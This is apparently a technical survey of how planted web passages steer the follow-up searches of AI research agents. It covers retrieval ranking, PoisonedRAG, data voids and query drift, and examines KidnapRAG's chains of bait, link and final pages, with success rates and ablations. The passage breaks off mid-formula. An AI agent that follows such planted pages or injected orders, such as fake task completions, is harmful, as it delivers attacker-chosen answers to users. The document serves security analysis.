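# Planted Passages That Steer the Follow-up Searches of AI Research Agents

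## How research agents search and where planted text enters

An AI research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching, reading the results, and searching again until it has enough to write. A deep research agent, such as those offered by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, produces a long report with citations. A single session can take in hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The user types one question, called the root question, and the agent writes all the other queries.

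That last fact separates research agents from earlier systems. In plain retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software uses the user's question as the search query, fetches a fixed number of passages and gives them to the model, which answers. The only search happens before the model has done any reasoning. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that the model cannot ask for something it turns out to need or repair a bad first search. Such a system cannot answer a question whose second half depends on the answer to its first half unless the one search happens to bring up both. An attacker has one known question to write for, and the widely cited PoisonedRAG attack works this way.

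### One round of the loop

The agent starts with a root question, Q, and an empty history, h, which will hold everything it reasons, searches for and reads during the session. In round t, the model reads Q and h, works out in words what information it still needs, and writes a query, q_t. The retriever, which ranks documents against a query, returns the best K of them as a set, D_t. The software then adds the reasoning, q_t and D_t to h for the next round. The rounds end when the model writes an answer instead of another query, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Any query after the first is a follow-up query.

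The notation is lightly simplified from Xu, Hua and Xiao's *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026). In the system they test, the software joins Q to each q_t before retrieval, so the user's own words have some influence on the ranking in every round. But in the original ReAct agent, the search command contains only the string that the model wrote.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation, and wrote worked examples by hand to show a model the pattern. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The first search, for the orogeny, returns an introduction that doesn't mention the eastern sector. A lookup within the same article finds a sentence that says the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions,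 so the next search adds "United States" and finds the range, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

The words "High Plains" came from one sentence in a Wikipedia article, not from the question. If that sentence had named another place, an agent following the pattern would have searched for that place instead.

### How a document reaches the top few

Keyword ranking scores documents by the query words they contain. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, so "orogeny" counts for much more than "area". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also marks down long documents, which would otherwise score higher just because they have more words. A page that uses none of the query's words scores zero, however relevant it is. Anyone who can guess a query's words can include them in planted text to raise the page's score.

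Embedding ranking compares texts by something closer to meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to questions and the passages that answer them. The retriever encodes the query, measures its similarity to each stored document (usually as an inner product, or as the cosine of the angle between the two lists) and returns the closest documents. A page about mountain building can therefore rank well for "orogeny" without containing the word. This makes exact wording less important to someone planting a page, and relevance to the topic more important.

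Some systems mix the two. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, an attack study, scored a document d against a search task s as

score(d, s) = 0.4 × BM25(d, s) + 0.6 × cos(d, s)

where cos is the similarity of the two embeddings. For each task a web search supplied m real pages, the experimenters added between one and five planted ones, and only the top m of the combined pool went on to the model. So a planted page had to push a genuine page out. The set-up does skip a hurdle, though. The experimenters put the planted pages into the pool themselves, which leaves open whether a commercial search engine would have returned them in the first place.

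The cut-off matters because agents rarely look past it. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to one open search service between June and December 2025. The service could return up to 100 documents per query, but agents asked for 1, 5 or 10 in about 92% of sessions and changed the number partway through in only 1.35%. A person who finds nothing useful on the first page of results can click through to the second, but an agent with K fixed at 10 never sees the eleventh result for that query.

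Research agents also retrieve many of the same documents repeatedly. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 recorded runs of the research agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, with ten documents retrieved per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and only 3.9 from the eighth onward. Consecutive queries in a run were much more similar (mean cosine similarity 0.657) than queries from unrelated runs (0.237), which presumably accounts for most of the repetition. A planted passage that ranks for one query therefore has a fair chance of ranking for the next. The similarity also implies that the agent's searches usually stay close to where they started, so steering them to a quite different topic may be difficult.

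### Step-by-step agents and planners

Researchers have mostly tested planted text on two designs, and the follow-up query comes about differently in each.

A step-by-step agent keeps one running history and chooses one action at a time. In ReAct, the simplest case, a general language model prompted with a few examples alternates between reasoning and searching. WebThinker, from Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), puts search inside a reasoning model's long chain of thought. When the model meets a gap in its knowledge, it calls a separate explorer process, which queries Bing, takes the top ten results, follows links on those pages and searches again if needed. The explorer then passes a short digest back to the main chain. A page can influence later searches both in the explorer, where the model reads the page itself, and in the main chain, which receives only the digest. Choi, Kim and colleagues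 (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, attacked both ReAct and WebThinker, but gave them the same embedding retriever (e5-large-v2) to make the comparison fair, so their WebThinker results were obtained without Bing.

A planner divides the root question into subtasks, smaller questions that are each searched separately, and uses the results to plan again. The open-source program gpt-researcher is the usual test bed. GPT Researcher's *Introducing Deep Research* (2025) explains the procedure, with code. A model first writes several queries, each with a stated goal, and the program runs them in parallel. Each branch produces results and follow-up questions. The program joins the branch's goal and follow-up questions into one text, uses it as the question for the next level, and repeats the process within that branch with half as many new branches (never fewer than two). The project's documentation page, GPT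 Researcher's *Deep Research*, gives defaults of four parallel paths and two levels, which means four branches at the first level and eight at the second.

That code passes the previous goal and the follow-up questions to the next level, but not the root question. Any remaining connection to the user's own words is through the model's paraphrase of them.

Pan and colleagues, who ran their main trials on gpt-researcher, report that a page can enter even earlier. The planner they describe retrieves pages before it writes any subtasks, so a page can help shape the plan itself. Each subtask's documents then become a sub-report, and if the depth setting allows it, each sub-report starts another round of planning. One bad subtask can therefore lead to a whole branch of research with its own searches, while the other branches carry on normally.

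Commercial products let the user see some of this process. OpenAI says ChatGPT's deep research proposes a plan that the user can change before the research starts, and lets the user follow progress and interrupt. Because the user approves the plan beforehand, someone would have to be watching the research to catch an odd query later on.

### What an attacker can do

Luo and colleagues grade attackers by capability, from C0 to C6:

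| Level | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker | The model invents a reference |
| C1 | Publish pages of their own | A site written to match a topic |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others | A wiki entry or a review |
| C3 | Put entries into the result list | An advertisement, a malicious search tool |
| C4 | Send requests to the agent | A user who wants a harmful report |
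| C5 | Watch queries or network traffic | A search provider |
| C6 | Control a supplier | A search service, a crawler, a sub-agent |

Planted text mainly involves C1 and C2. Such an attacker can publish a page or edit a public one, such as a forum thread, but has no access to the model, its prompts or the search ranking, and no control over whether or when an agent's search returns the page. C3 is much stronger because it removes the ranking problem. Luo and colleagues found that none of the 34 studies they coded examined C6. The attack by Xu and colleagues, who trained a hidden fault into the retriever itself, comes close to C6 and needs no planted text.

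Attackers with the same capabilities can know very different amounts, but papers in this area tend to call any attacker without inside access "black-box". Pan and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the user's queries, the model or the retriever. Yet their experiment used a separate set of five planted documents for each of 25 root questions, so whoever wrote them knew the topic. Choi and colleagues' attacker knows more. Several commercial services display the agent's intermediate steps and search queries, so this attacker enters the target question into the product, reads the queries and writes pages to match. That seems realistic for predictable questions, such as which product in some category is best, but much less so for a question that only one user will ever ask. Luo and colleagues want researchers to report what the attacker knows and can do for every trial, since success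 rates are not comparable otherwise. That seems right, and it applies to most of the success rates reported in this field.

### Prompt injection and generative engine optimization

Two better-known techniques use the same entry points. One is prompt injection, in which retrieved content contains text that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, when a user asks an agent to compare hotels, one of the review pages might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI reading it to rank a certain hotel first. The injection succeeds if the agent complies.

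Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. The owner of the same hotel might rewrite its site with quotable figures and clear headings, without including any instructions. Aggarwal and colleagues, who formalised the idea in 2024, reported that it could raise a page's visibility in generated answers by up to 40%, according to Luo and colleagues. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, but it starts to become manipulation when the claims are false or the text is of no use to human readers.

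A filter for hidden commands might catch the white text, but the rewritten site has no such commands to find.

Search steering is the use of planted passages, with or without a command, to change which follow-up queries an agent writes. It is possible because the model writes each query from the question Q and from h, which contains every set of documents D_t retrieved so far. The user supplies Q, but people unknown to the user write the documents, which are inputs to the next query just as the question is. According to Xu and colleagues, a manipulated D_t can affect later queries, the round in which the agent stops, and the final answer.

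It is harder to say how strongly real agents depend on D_t. For each query in their logs, Ning and colleagues checked whether the words that were not in the previous query appeared in documents returned by earlier searches. On average, 54% did. The share was 78% when the agent was narrowing its query and 21% when it was more or less repeating itself. The measure can undercount the documents' influence because it counts only exact matches and misses paraphrase. It can also overcount, because any page on the right topic will contain words the model might have thought of unaided, so the study does not claim that the documents caused the queries. In 48% of sessions the agent made only one query, so there was no follow-up search to steer. In the rest, text from strangers was available to the agent when it chose what to search for next.

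## Why a query the agent writes is a different target from a fixed question

To corrupt the answer to a fixed question, an attacker has to get a planted page into the results of one search, and can tailor the page to the question's exact wording. A research agent may search again and find legitimate pages, so the attack can fail even if the first search retrieves the planted page. But if that page affects the wording of the agent's next query, the attacker influences which pages the next search retrieves, and a search that might have corrected the error can return more planted text instead.

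### Poisoning a fixed question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference point for fixed-query poisoning, considers an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer to it, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few passages to the collection that the system searches, but can't read the collection or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker doesn't know the retriever either.

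Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that each planted passage has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads only that passage. The reasoning is that a passage that produces this answer by itself will probably still have some influence when the model also reads legitimate passages. The conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question ranks very well but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one per condition. When they had no access to the retriever, they used the question itself as the retrieval part, because it is the closest possible match.

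They planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, in a collection of 2.68 million. The retriever returned five passages per question, and the model, PaLM 2, gave the chosen answer 97% of the time. On two other question sets the figures were 99% (HotpotQA) and 91% (MS-MARCO). Simpler attacks on Natural Questions show what each condition contributes:

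| Planted text | Planted share of the five results | Chosen answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| The persuasive passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question and persuasive passage together | 96% | 97% |

The test in the bottom row also favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned only five, so the model usually read no honest ones. When Zou and colleagues let the retriever return more than five, honest passages came in and the success rate fell. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

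All of this takes the query as given. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes PoisonedRAG as a targeted attack, which seeks a chosen wrong answer to a designated query. The survey also describes attacks that use a small set of passages to rank for many different queries, but there too the attacker tries to cover whatever queries arrive, not to change them. Pan and colleagues use the term "retrieval independence" for the underlying assumption that a misleading passage has no effect on which questions come next.

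### What changes for the attacker

An attacker who knows the root question still has to guess the queries an agent will write. PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question, but not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question before the search, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79% on the three question sets. An agent's queries can differ from the question much more than a rewording does. For example, an agent asked whether two plants are both orchids may search for each plant separately, so neither query contains the whole question.

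To steer an agent's searches, an attacker has to guess one early query well, without the certainty that a fixed question gives. Knowing the topic and how agents usually start on it may be enough for a common question but of little use for an unusual one. After that early query, the attacker can suggest the later ones, and the pages written for them needn't mention the user's question, so one set of pages could serve many questions.

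The ranking problem changes too. A PoisonedRAG passage competes with every legitimate page on the question, and one place among the results is often not enough. When Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five results were planted, the attack's success rate became very high only with more than three. They suspect that with fewer, the model could still answer some questions from the legitimate passages. A page meant to suggest a new query needs only one place in the results of one search, provided the model takes up the suggestion. The pages it leads to must then rank for the new query, where the competition depends on what the query contains.

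But the attacker now has to get through several searches instead of one. Success in one round doesn't guarantee success over the whole session, because the attacker doesn't directly control the agent's later queries, its reasoning or its decision to stop. Xu and colleagues make this point about attacks on the retriever, and it applies equally to planted text.

The first step of steering an agent is arguably easier than what PoisonedRAG does. PoisonedRAG has to make the model state something false, while a steering page only has to make a search look worthwhile. A model can search for a claim without believing it, and a careful agent might search for a strange claim precisely because it doubts it. But unless the attacker only wants to waste the agent's searches, the pages that the new query finds must still meet the generation condition, so steering adds a requirement to the attack.

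In the planner that Pan and colleagues describe, the detour is a subtask. If planted pages influence the plan, one subtask may closely match the planted narrative, and its search is then more likely to return further planted pages. The unaffected subtasks don't correct it, because the design has no step that checks subtasks against one another.

### Recovery, and what an inspector would see

An agent can recover from a bad page by searching again, and PoisonedRAG does worse against agents. Zou and colleagues measured success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on three question sets with a ReAct agent, against 97%, 99% and 91% with plain RAG. This drop is much larger than the one from rewording alone, which suggests that being able to search again matters. But the agent's queries may also have differed more from the planted text than GPT-4's rewordings did, and the test didn't separate the two explanations.

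Choi and colleagues used PoisonedRAG as a baseline, and it produced the attacker's answer in at most 10% of cases across two agent designs, four models and three question sets. Their attacker wanted a harmful response instead of a plausible wrong fact, which probably explains part of the gap with the earlier figures. In a run they print on the question about two orchids, one planted page contradicted the correct answer. The model wrote that the information was conflicting, went back to the question and searched for the other orchid, as it would have done without the attack.

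The recovery depended entirely on that query. If the model had searched for something the planted page named, it would have been checking one planted page against others. The main difference between the two kinds of attack is that fixed-query poisoning has to survive the agent's next search, while search steering uses that search to lead the agent to more planted pages.

Someone inspecting the system afterwards would also find different evidence in the two cases. With a fixed question, they would have a known query, a short list of passages and a false answer to compare with the truth. In the simplest form of PoisonedRAG, the planted passages begin with the user's question. Automatic checks did less well. When Zou and colleagues filtered passages by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, a threshold strict enough to catch the planted passages also removed a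 large fraction of legitimate ones.

With steering, the first page may contain nothing false. It might only introduce a term and imply that the term matters. Each query then looks reasonable beside the page that came before it, and the change of direction is visible only when someone compares the later queries with the root question. Searching for a term the agent has just read is not suspicious in itself. In the worked example from the original ReAct paper, the agent had to take "High Plains" from an article to answer correctly. An inspector would need the full record of queries and results, and would still have to decide which detours were caused by a planted passage.

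### Rare terms and data voids

In the orchid example, an agent that searches its original question again finds many legitimate pages on orchids. But a planted page can introduce a term that almost nobody else uses. If the agent searches for that term, it will find hardly any legitimate pages, so the attacker can largely control the results.

The keyword formula makes the advantage easy to calculate. In a common version of BM25, the weight of a word is

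weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100,000 of them has a weight of about 2.3. A word found in five has a weight of about 12.1. One match on the rare word is therefore worth about as much as five matches on common ones, and if the attacker wrote all five documents, no honest page can earn that score.

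Embedding retrievers weaken the effect. An encoder has no learned meaning for an invented word and builds its representation from fragments, so the other words in the query influence the ranking more. A legitimate page on the same general subject could still rank. The attacker's advantage should be greatest with keyword search, or when the query contains little except the rare term. It should be smaller in systems like the one Xu and colleagues tested, where the software adds the root question to every query. Choi and colleagues use planted pages that suggest invented names found only in the attacker's documents.

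The idea is older than research agents. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) calls a search term a data void when there is little relevant material for it, or only bad material. Its example of an easy target was "Harrold-Oklaunion", a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. The results were mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town, so anyone willing to write new pages and do a little search optimisation could reach the front page. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone past that page.

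They also described how people arrive at such terms. Some come across them by chance, but manipulators direct others by "leaving trails on other pages". Someone with a website about Harrold-Oklaunion could edit Wikipedia entries to say that a person came from there, and curious readers would search for the place name. This is search steering with a human in place of the agent, because the first page supplies only the term and the reader does the searching.

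A later edition of the report, Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids*, sorts the voids into five types. The type closest to an invented term is the "strategic new term". Manipulators coin a phrase, build a collection of pages around it, and only then spread it more widely, often through the news media. The pages have to be ready when the first searchers arrive, and an agent may search for the phrase a few seconds after reading it.

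New terms also have ordinary uses. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that new brands already looked for unique names and search terms they could own. Manipulators seemed different to her and Golebiewski because they wanted a whole set of pages around the term, not visits to a single website, so that a curious reader would find more to read wherever they clicked. She also says that search engines at the time never told users there was too little information on a topic, because their designers had built them to return something.

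### Evidence from people who search

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, measured what happens when people search using a misleading article's own wording. In the last of five experiments, participants judged news articles within 72 hours of publication, and one group had to search Google first. A browser extension recorded their queries and the top ten results. News sites counted as unreliable if they scored below 60 with the rating service NewsGuard.

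About 9% of the queries were the exact headline or web address of a false or misleading article. Of those, 77% returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of the other queries. Part of that difference comes from Google returning the article itself. With the original article removed, the figures were 57% and 18%.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries containing that full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable result, while none of those containing "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did. The phrase is an unusual combination of ordinary English words. An attacker may well prefer a phrase like that to an invented term because it looks less odd to the model and to anyone reading the query log, although more legitimate pages will match it.

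The participants chose their own queries, so these figures show an association and don't prove that the wording caused the bad results. People with lower digital literacy, for instance, were more likely to paste in the headline or address. A language model may also borrow a source's wording more or less often than these human participants did.

Asking people to search raised their belief in false articles by about 6 to 11 percentage points in the five experiments. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching. These people were checking a doubtful claim, as one would want an agent to do. Search results can make the claim look better supported if the sites that repeat it are also the ones that use its vocabulary.

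### Query drift

Search engineers have known since the 1960s and 1970s that using results to write the next query can go wrong without any attacker. In relevance feedback, a user marks some of the first results as relevant and the software revises the query accordingly. The Rocchio algorithm, from the early 1960s, treats the query and the documents as lists of word weights and computes

new query = α × old query + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the irrelevant documents)

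where α, β and γ are weights chosen by whoever builds the system. In the automatic version, called pseudo-relevance feedback, nobody marks anything. The software assumes that the top few results are relevant, and the last term usually drops out.

When the assumption holds, as it often does, the revised query finds useful pages that the original words missed. But suppose someone searches for "olive oil prices" and most of the top results concern a drought in Spain. The revised query gives weight to "Spain" and "drought", so the next results are even more about Spain, and pages about prices in Italy or Greece may drop out. This is called query drift, and it happens because the software can't identify which features of the first results the user cares about.

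A research agent does something similar, but uses a language model instead of averaging. The weight α corresponds to how much the user's question counts in each new query. It is fairly high when the software adds the root question to every search. GPT Researcher's recursive code drops the root question after the first level, so α is effectively close to zero from then on.

A language model can take one phrase from one page and make it the entire next query, which makes the agent easier to steer than Rocchio's formula. In the formula, a single odd document among ten contributes only a tenth of the average, so it can't move the query far. A model can also ignore nine documents that it judges irrelevant, which the formula can't do.

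### An illustrative example

The numbers below are invented to show how the loop behaves and don't describe any real agent.

Suppose 20% of the results are planted for an ordinary query and 80% for a query containing the attacker's term. Suppose also that the chance of the agent using the term in its next query is 0.75 times the share of planted results it has just seen.

In the first round the agent sees 20%. The chance that its second query contains the term is 0.75 × 20% = 15%. The expected planted share in the second round is therefore 85% of 20 plus 15% of 80, or 29%. Repeating the calculation gives 33% in the third round. In general,

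next share = 20% + 0.45 × current share

where 0.45 is 0.75 multiplied by the gap between 80% and 20%. The share stops rising when both sides are equal, at 20% ÷ 0.55, or about 36%.

| Expected planted share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may pick up the term | 20% | 29% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 36% |
| The same query every time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
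| No planted page in ordinary results | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over many sessions. In any one session, a round has either 20% or 80% planted results. After an ordinary query, the agent has a 15% chance of using the term in its next query. After a query containing the term, the chance is 60%. A typical session would therefore show short runs of queries containing the term, averaging two and a half queries each, with ordinary searches between them. Someone reading a single log might see only a brief tangent.

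The bottom row matters most to an attacker. If no planted page appears for ordinary queries, the agent never sees the term and never searches for it, even though 80% of the results for the term would have been planted. If one search happened to return 20% planted results and ordinary queries otherwise returned none, the expected share would fall to 12% in the next round, then to 7%, and keep falling towards zero.

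The attacker therefore has to get that first page into the results, but the agent may run several searches in which it could appear. If a planted page had a 10% chance of appearing in each of GPT Researcher's four parallel first-level searches, independently, it would have a 34% chance of appearing in at least one.

The weakest part of the example is the 0.75 rule, which makes the agent's response proportional to the planted share. A model might ignore a term until it appears on several pages, in which case a 20% share might never have an effect. Or one well-placed sentence might be enough, in which case the share would hardly matter. The levelling-off seems plausible, since Pan and colleagues found that the weighted share of a report's claims matching the planted narrative stayed between 13% and 16% as they increased the depth of research.

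In a scripted trail, each planted page names the next search, and the agent has to follow every step to reach the page with the attacker's answer. If it follows each suggestion 90% of the time, it completes five steps with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it follows each one 75% of the time, the probability drops to 24%. A single return to the root question breaks the trail, whereas in the drifting case the agent can return to its question and pick up the term again later. But a trail can start from one page that the agent reads once, and if the suggested terms are rare enough, every later search can return almost nothing except planted text.

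The 59% assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. An agent that has followed three suggestions has a history full of planted text, which may affect whether it follows the next one, and some models may be more likely than others to follow suggestions at every step. If 90% of sessions followed every step and the rest followed none, the trail would succeed 90% of the time, even though compliance at the first step would still be 90%. The success rate for the whole trail therefore has to be measured by running complete sessions, because the rate at each step doesn't determine it.

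## Attack trials with documents that tell the agent what to search next

KidnapRAG, which Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, tests a scripted trail of planted documents. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent's final answer contains what the attacker wanted, so the trial measures complete sessions. It also tests versions of the attack with parts missing, which help to show why the trail works.

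### Bait, links and a final page

The attacker plants three kinds of pages. A bait page ranks for a query the agent is likely to write and suggests a new query. A link page comes up for the suggested query, gives the agent a reason to continue, and suggests another query. After up to four link pages, the agent reaches the final page, which supplies the attacker's answer.

The bait has to look relevant to the user's question while drawing the agent away from that question. Choi and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-30B, write bait for each query they saw the agent make. The bait mentions the facts the agent is looking for but casts doubt on them, and presents the search it suggests as a step towards the agent's goal.

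The suggested query contains an invented name, so almost no other pages match it and the attacker's pages rank without tuning. The researchers wrote the links and the final page by hand once and reused them for every question, whether it concerned plants or film directors, changing only the bait.

The trials used five versions of each planted page. A question that takes the agent three searches therefore requires 15 bait pages, and a trail with four links adds 25 pages that the attacker can reuse.

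### The orchid question

In one run that Choi and colleagues print, the question is whether two plants, Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya, are both orchids. Two older attacks fail on it. The first inserts an order to drop the task and output a harmful phrase, but the model writes that it should concentrate on the original question and searches for the second plant. The other attack uses a page that contradicts the true answer, and it fails in the same way.

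In the KidnapRAG run, the first search returns bait claiming that "Broughtonia" isn't a valid genus name and suggesting a search for a famous quotation by a made-up person. The agent runs that search, the results suggest another one about the same person, and so on. The sixth search is the fifth in a row about this person, and the agent still hasn't looked up Laeliocattleya. That search returns the final page, and the agent gives the harmful phrase as its answer.

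The older attacks put their text next to an unanswered question about orchids, and the model went back to the question. With KidnapRAG, each new page covered the topic the previous page had suggested, so nothing in the results reminded the agent of orchids. But anyone reading the log would notice five searches for an unknown person in a session about botany.

### How the trial worked

The trial used 100 questions from each of three test sets. All three contain multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on facts from more than one document, so an agent normally has to search more than once.

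- HotpotQA has questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. Some, like the orchid question, compare two things.
- MuSiQue joins simple questions into chains of two to four steps, where the answer to one step supplies a name that the next step needs. A question of this type might ask where the director of a certain film was born.
- 2WikiMultihopQA uses templates filled from Wikipedia and from Wikidata, a database of facts. Typical questions ask which of two films came out first, or who somebody's grandfather was.

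The agents searched fixed collections instead of the web. The HotpotQA collection had 5.2 million documents, but the other two were small, with 48,315 for MuSiQue and 125,760 for 2WikiMultihopQA.

Choi and colleagues ran the ReAct agent with two ordinary instruction-following models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They ran WebThinker with two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1-32B trained for WebThinker. Every setup used e5-large-v2 as the retriever.

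The researchers first ran each question without planted documents and recorded the agent's queries. For each query, they then planted five documents that began with that query, as in PoisonedRAG. They gave all seven rival attacks the same ranking advantage, so that the comparison would depend on how the documents affected the agent once retrieved, not on how well they ranked.

The researchers chose a harmful phrase, whose wording they withheld, and counted an attack as successful if that phrase appeared in the response. They separately recorded whether the correct answer appeared.

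### How often it succeeded

All the figures below are percentages of the 100 questions in each set.

| Model | Question set | KidnapRAG success | PoisonedRAG success | Correct, no attack | Correct, KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ReAct) | HotpotQA | 39 | 8 | 68 | 20 |
| | MuSiQue | 66 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 54 | 2 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (ReAct) | HotpotQA | 64 | 8 | 75 | 20 |
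| | MuSiQue | 78 | 4 | 38 | 1 |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 62 | 0 | 54 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B (WebThinker) | HotpotQA | 51 | 4 | 71 | 35 |
| | MuSiQue | 57 | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 46 | 2 | 57 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (WebThinker) | HotpotQA | 23 | 9 | 68 | 46 |
| | MuSiQue | 53 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 39 | 2 | 58 | 20 |

KidnapRAG succeeded far more often than PoisonedRAG in every row. It also caused some wrong answers that did not contain the attacker's phrase. With Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, 39% of responses contained the phrase and 20% contained the correct answer, so at least 41% contained neither, whereas only 32% of answers were wrong without an attack.

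All four models were most vulnerable on MuSiQue, the set where they also did worst without an attack. Harder questions may take more searches, each of which can return bait, or a model that hasn't found an answer may be more willing to follow a suggestion. The trial doesn't separate these explanations.

The comparison with PoisonedRAG makes KidnapRAG look stronger than it is, because PoisonedRAG wasn't the strongest competing attack. The full results include an attack called Fake Completion, in which a planted passage contains a false statement that the user's task is finished, followed by a new task. With Qwen2.5, it succeeded 35%, 61% and 53% of the time on the three sets, compared with 39%, 66% and 54% for KidnapRAG. Choi and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty and couldn't distinguish the two attacks on any of the three sets.

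So with Qwen2.5, the bait and links added little to a single planted order. Fake Completion rarely worked on the other three models, where it never exceeded 18%. KidnapRAG beat the best rival on those models by 14 to 57 percentage points, and all nine differences were statistically significant. Linking documents into a trail seems to matter mainly for models that don't follow a planted order immediately.

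The researchers repeated the trial with a database command as the target answer. KidnapRAG's success rate ranged from 17% to 66%. Compared with the earlier trial, it was lower with Llama and DeepSeek on all three datasets and higher with QwQ on two of them. With Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a rival attack that combines several injection techniques did slightly better than KidnapRAG, 42% to 39%.

### Removing parts of the trail

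The most informative results come from versions of the attack with parts removed. The table gives success rates for QwQ on HotpotQA, where the full attack reached 51%, and average success rates over all twelve combinations of model and question set.

| Version of the attack | QwQ-32B on HotpotQA | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51% | 53% |
| Without links | 19% | 35% |
| Without bait | 9% | 19% |
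| All the text merged into one page | 6% | 19% |
| Without the final page | 0% | 0% |

The merged version tests the central claim by putting the same attack content as the complete trail into one document, so the agent has no further searches to make. Success fell from 51% to 6%, which suggests that the text alone does not explain why the trail works. Success also fell in all the other combinations, although with Qwen2.5 on MuSiQue the merged page still succeeded 41% of the time, against 66% for the trail.

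Removing the final page reduced the attack's success rate to zero because no other page contains the attacker's phrase. Llama's score on HotpotQA still fell from 75% to 18%, about as far as it fell under the complete attack, so someone who only wants the agent to fail could omit the false answer. The reasoning models' scores fell less on the same questions, from 71% to 61% for QwQ and from 68% to 60% for DeepSeek. WebThinker allowed up to ten searches, so these agents may have had some left after following the remaining planted pages, but the two designs differ in too many ways to be sure.

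The fall from 51% to 6% could partly reflect the wording of the final page, however. In the text Choi and colleagues print, that page's instruction applies only if the agent's search history includes certain earlier steps. An agent given the merged page has no such history, so if it read the text literally it would have a reason not to comply.

Five of the seven rival attacks, including Fake Completion, have the same problem. They used this final page as their instruction so that every attack would deliver the same order, but the researchers wrote the page for the end of a trail. Still, Qwen2.5 obeyed it 61% of the time on MuSiQue when Fake Completion delivered it, so the condition clearly doesn't stop every model. A cleaner test would give each version a final page written to stand alone.

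### Longer trails

In the trial, adding links to a trail raised the chance of reaching the end, up to a point. If the steps were independent, each extra link would have lowered it.

| Number of links | Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA | Llama on HotpotQA | QwQ on HotpotQA | DeepSeek on HotpotQA | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 51% | 19% | 3% | 35% |
| 1 | 34% | 46% | 26% | 8% | 34% |
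| 2 | 35% | 61% | 45% | 18% | 49% |
| 3 | 37% | 64% | 51% | 19% | 51% |
| 4 | 39% | 54% | 31% | 23% | 48% |

Longer trails became less effective at four links, most clearly with QwQ, where the rate fell from 51% to 31%. But the gain up to that point means the steps can't be independent. Each detour seems to make the agent more willing to take the next one, or to accept the final page's claims.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the best length depends on the agent's design, but design can't be the whole explanation. On HotpotQA, the best length was three links for Llama and four for Qwen2.5, although both ran in ReAct. With 100 questions per cell, differences of a few points may also be noise. For instance, the 95% confidence interval for QwQ's 51% runs from 41% to 61%.

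The average rises from 34% with one link to 49% with two, but the content of the added page may matter as much as the extra search. The researchers wrote four link pages in a fixed order. Their one-link trail uses only the second page, and their two-link trail adds the first, which they wrote to follow the bait. Swapping the order of the pages, or padding a trail with neutral pages, would separate the two effects.

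The headline success rates use whichever number of links did best for each model and question set, as measured on the same 100 questions. That inflates the rates, but apparently not by much, since using three links throughout would have given an average of 51% instead of 53%.

### Where the agent's reasoning went

Choi and colleagues also tried to measure the steering itself. Their first score, path divergence, compares the agent's reasoning with and without the attack. They turn every step of reasoning into an embedding and match up the two sequences with dynamic time warping, a method that aligns sequences of different lengths. The score is

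divergence = α × (average distance between matched steps) / 2 + (1 − α) × (average distance between matched changes of direction) / 2

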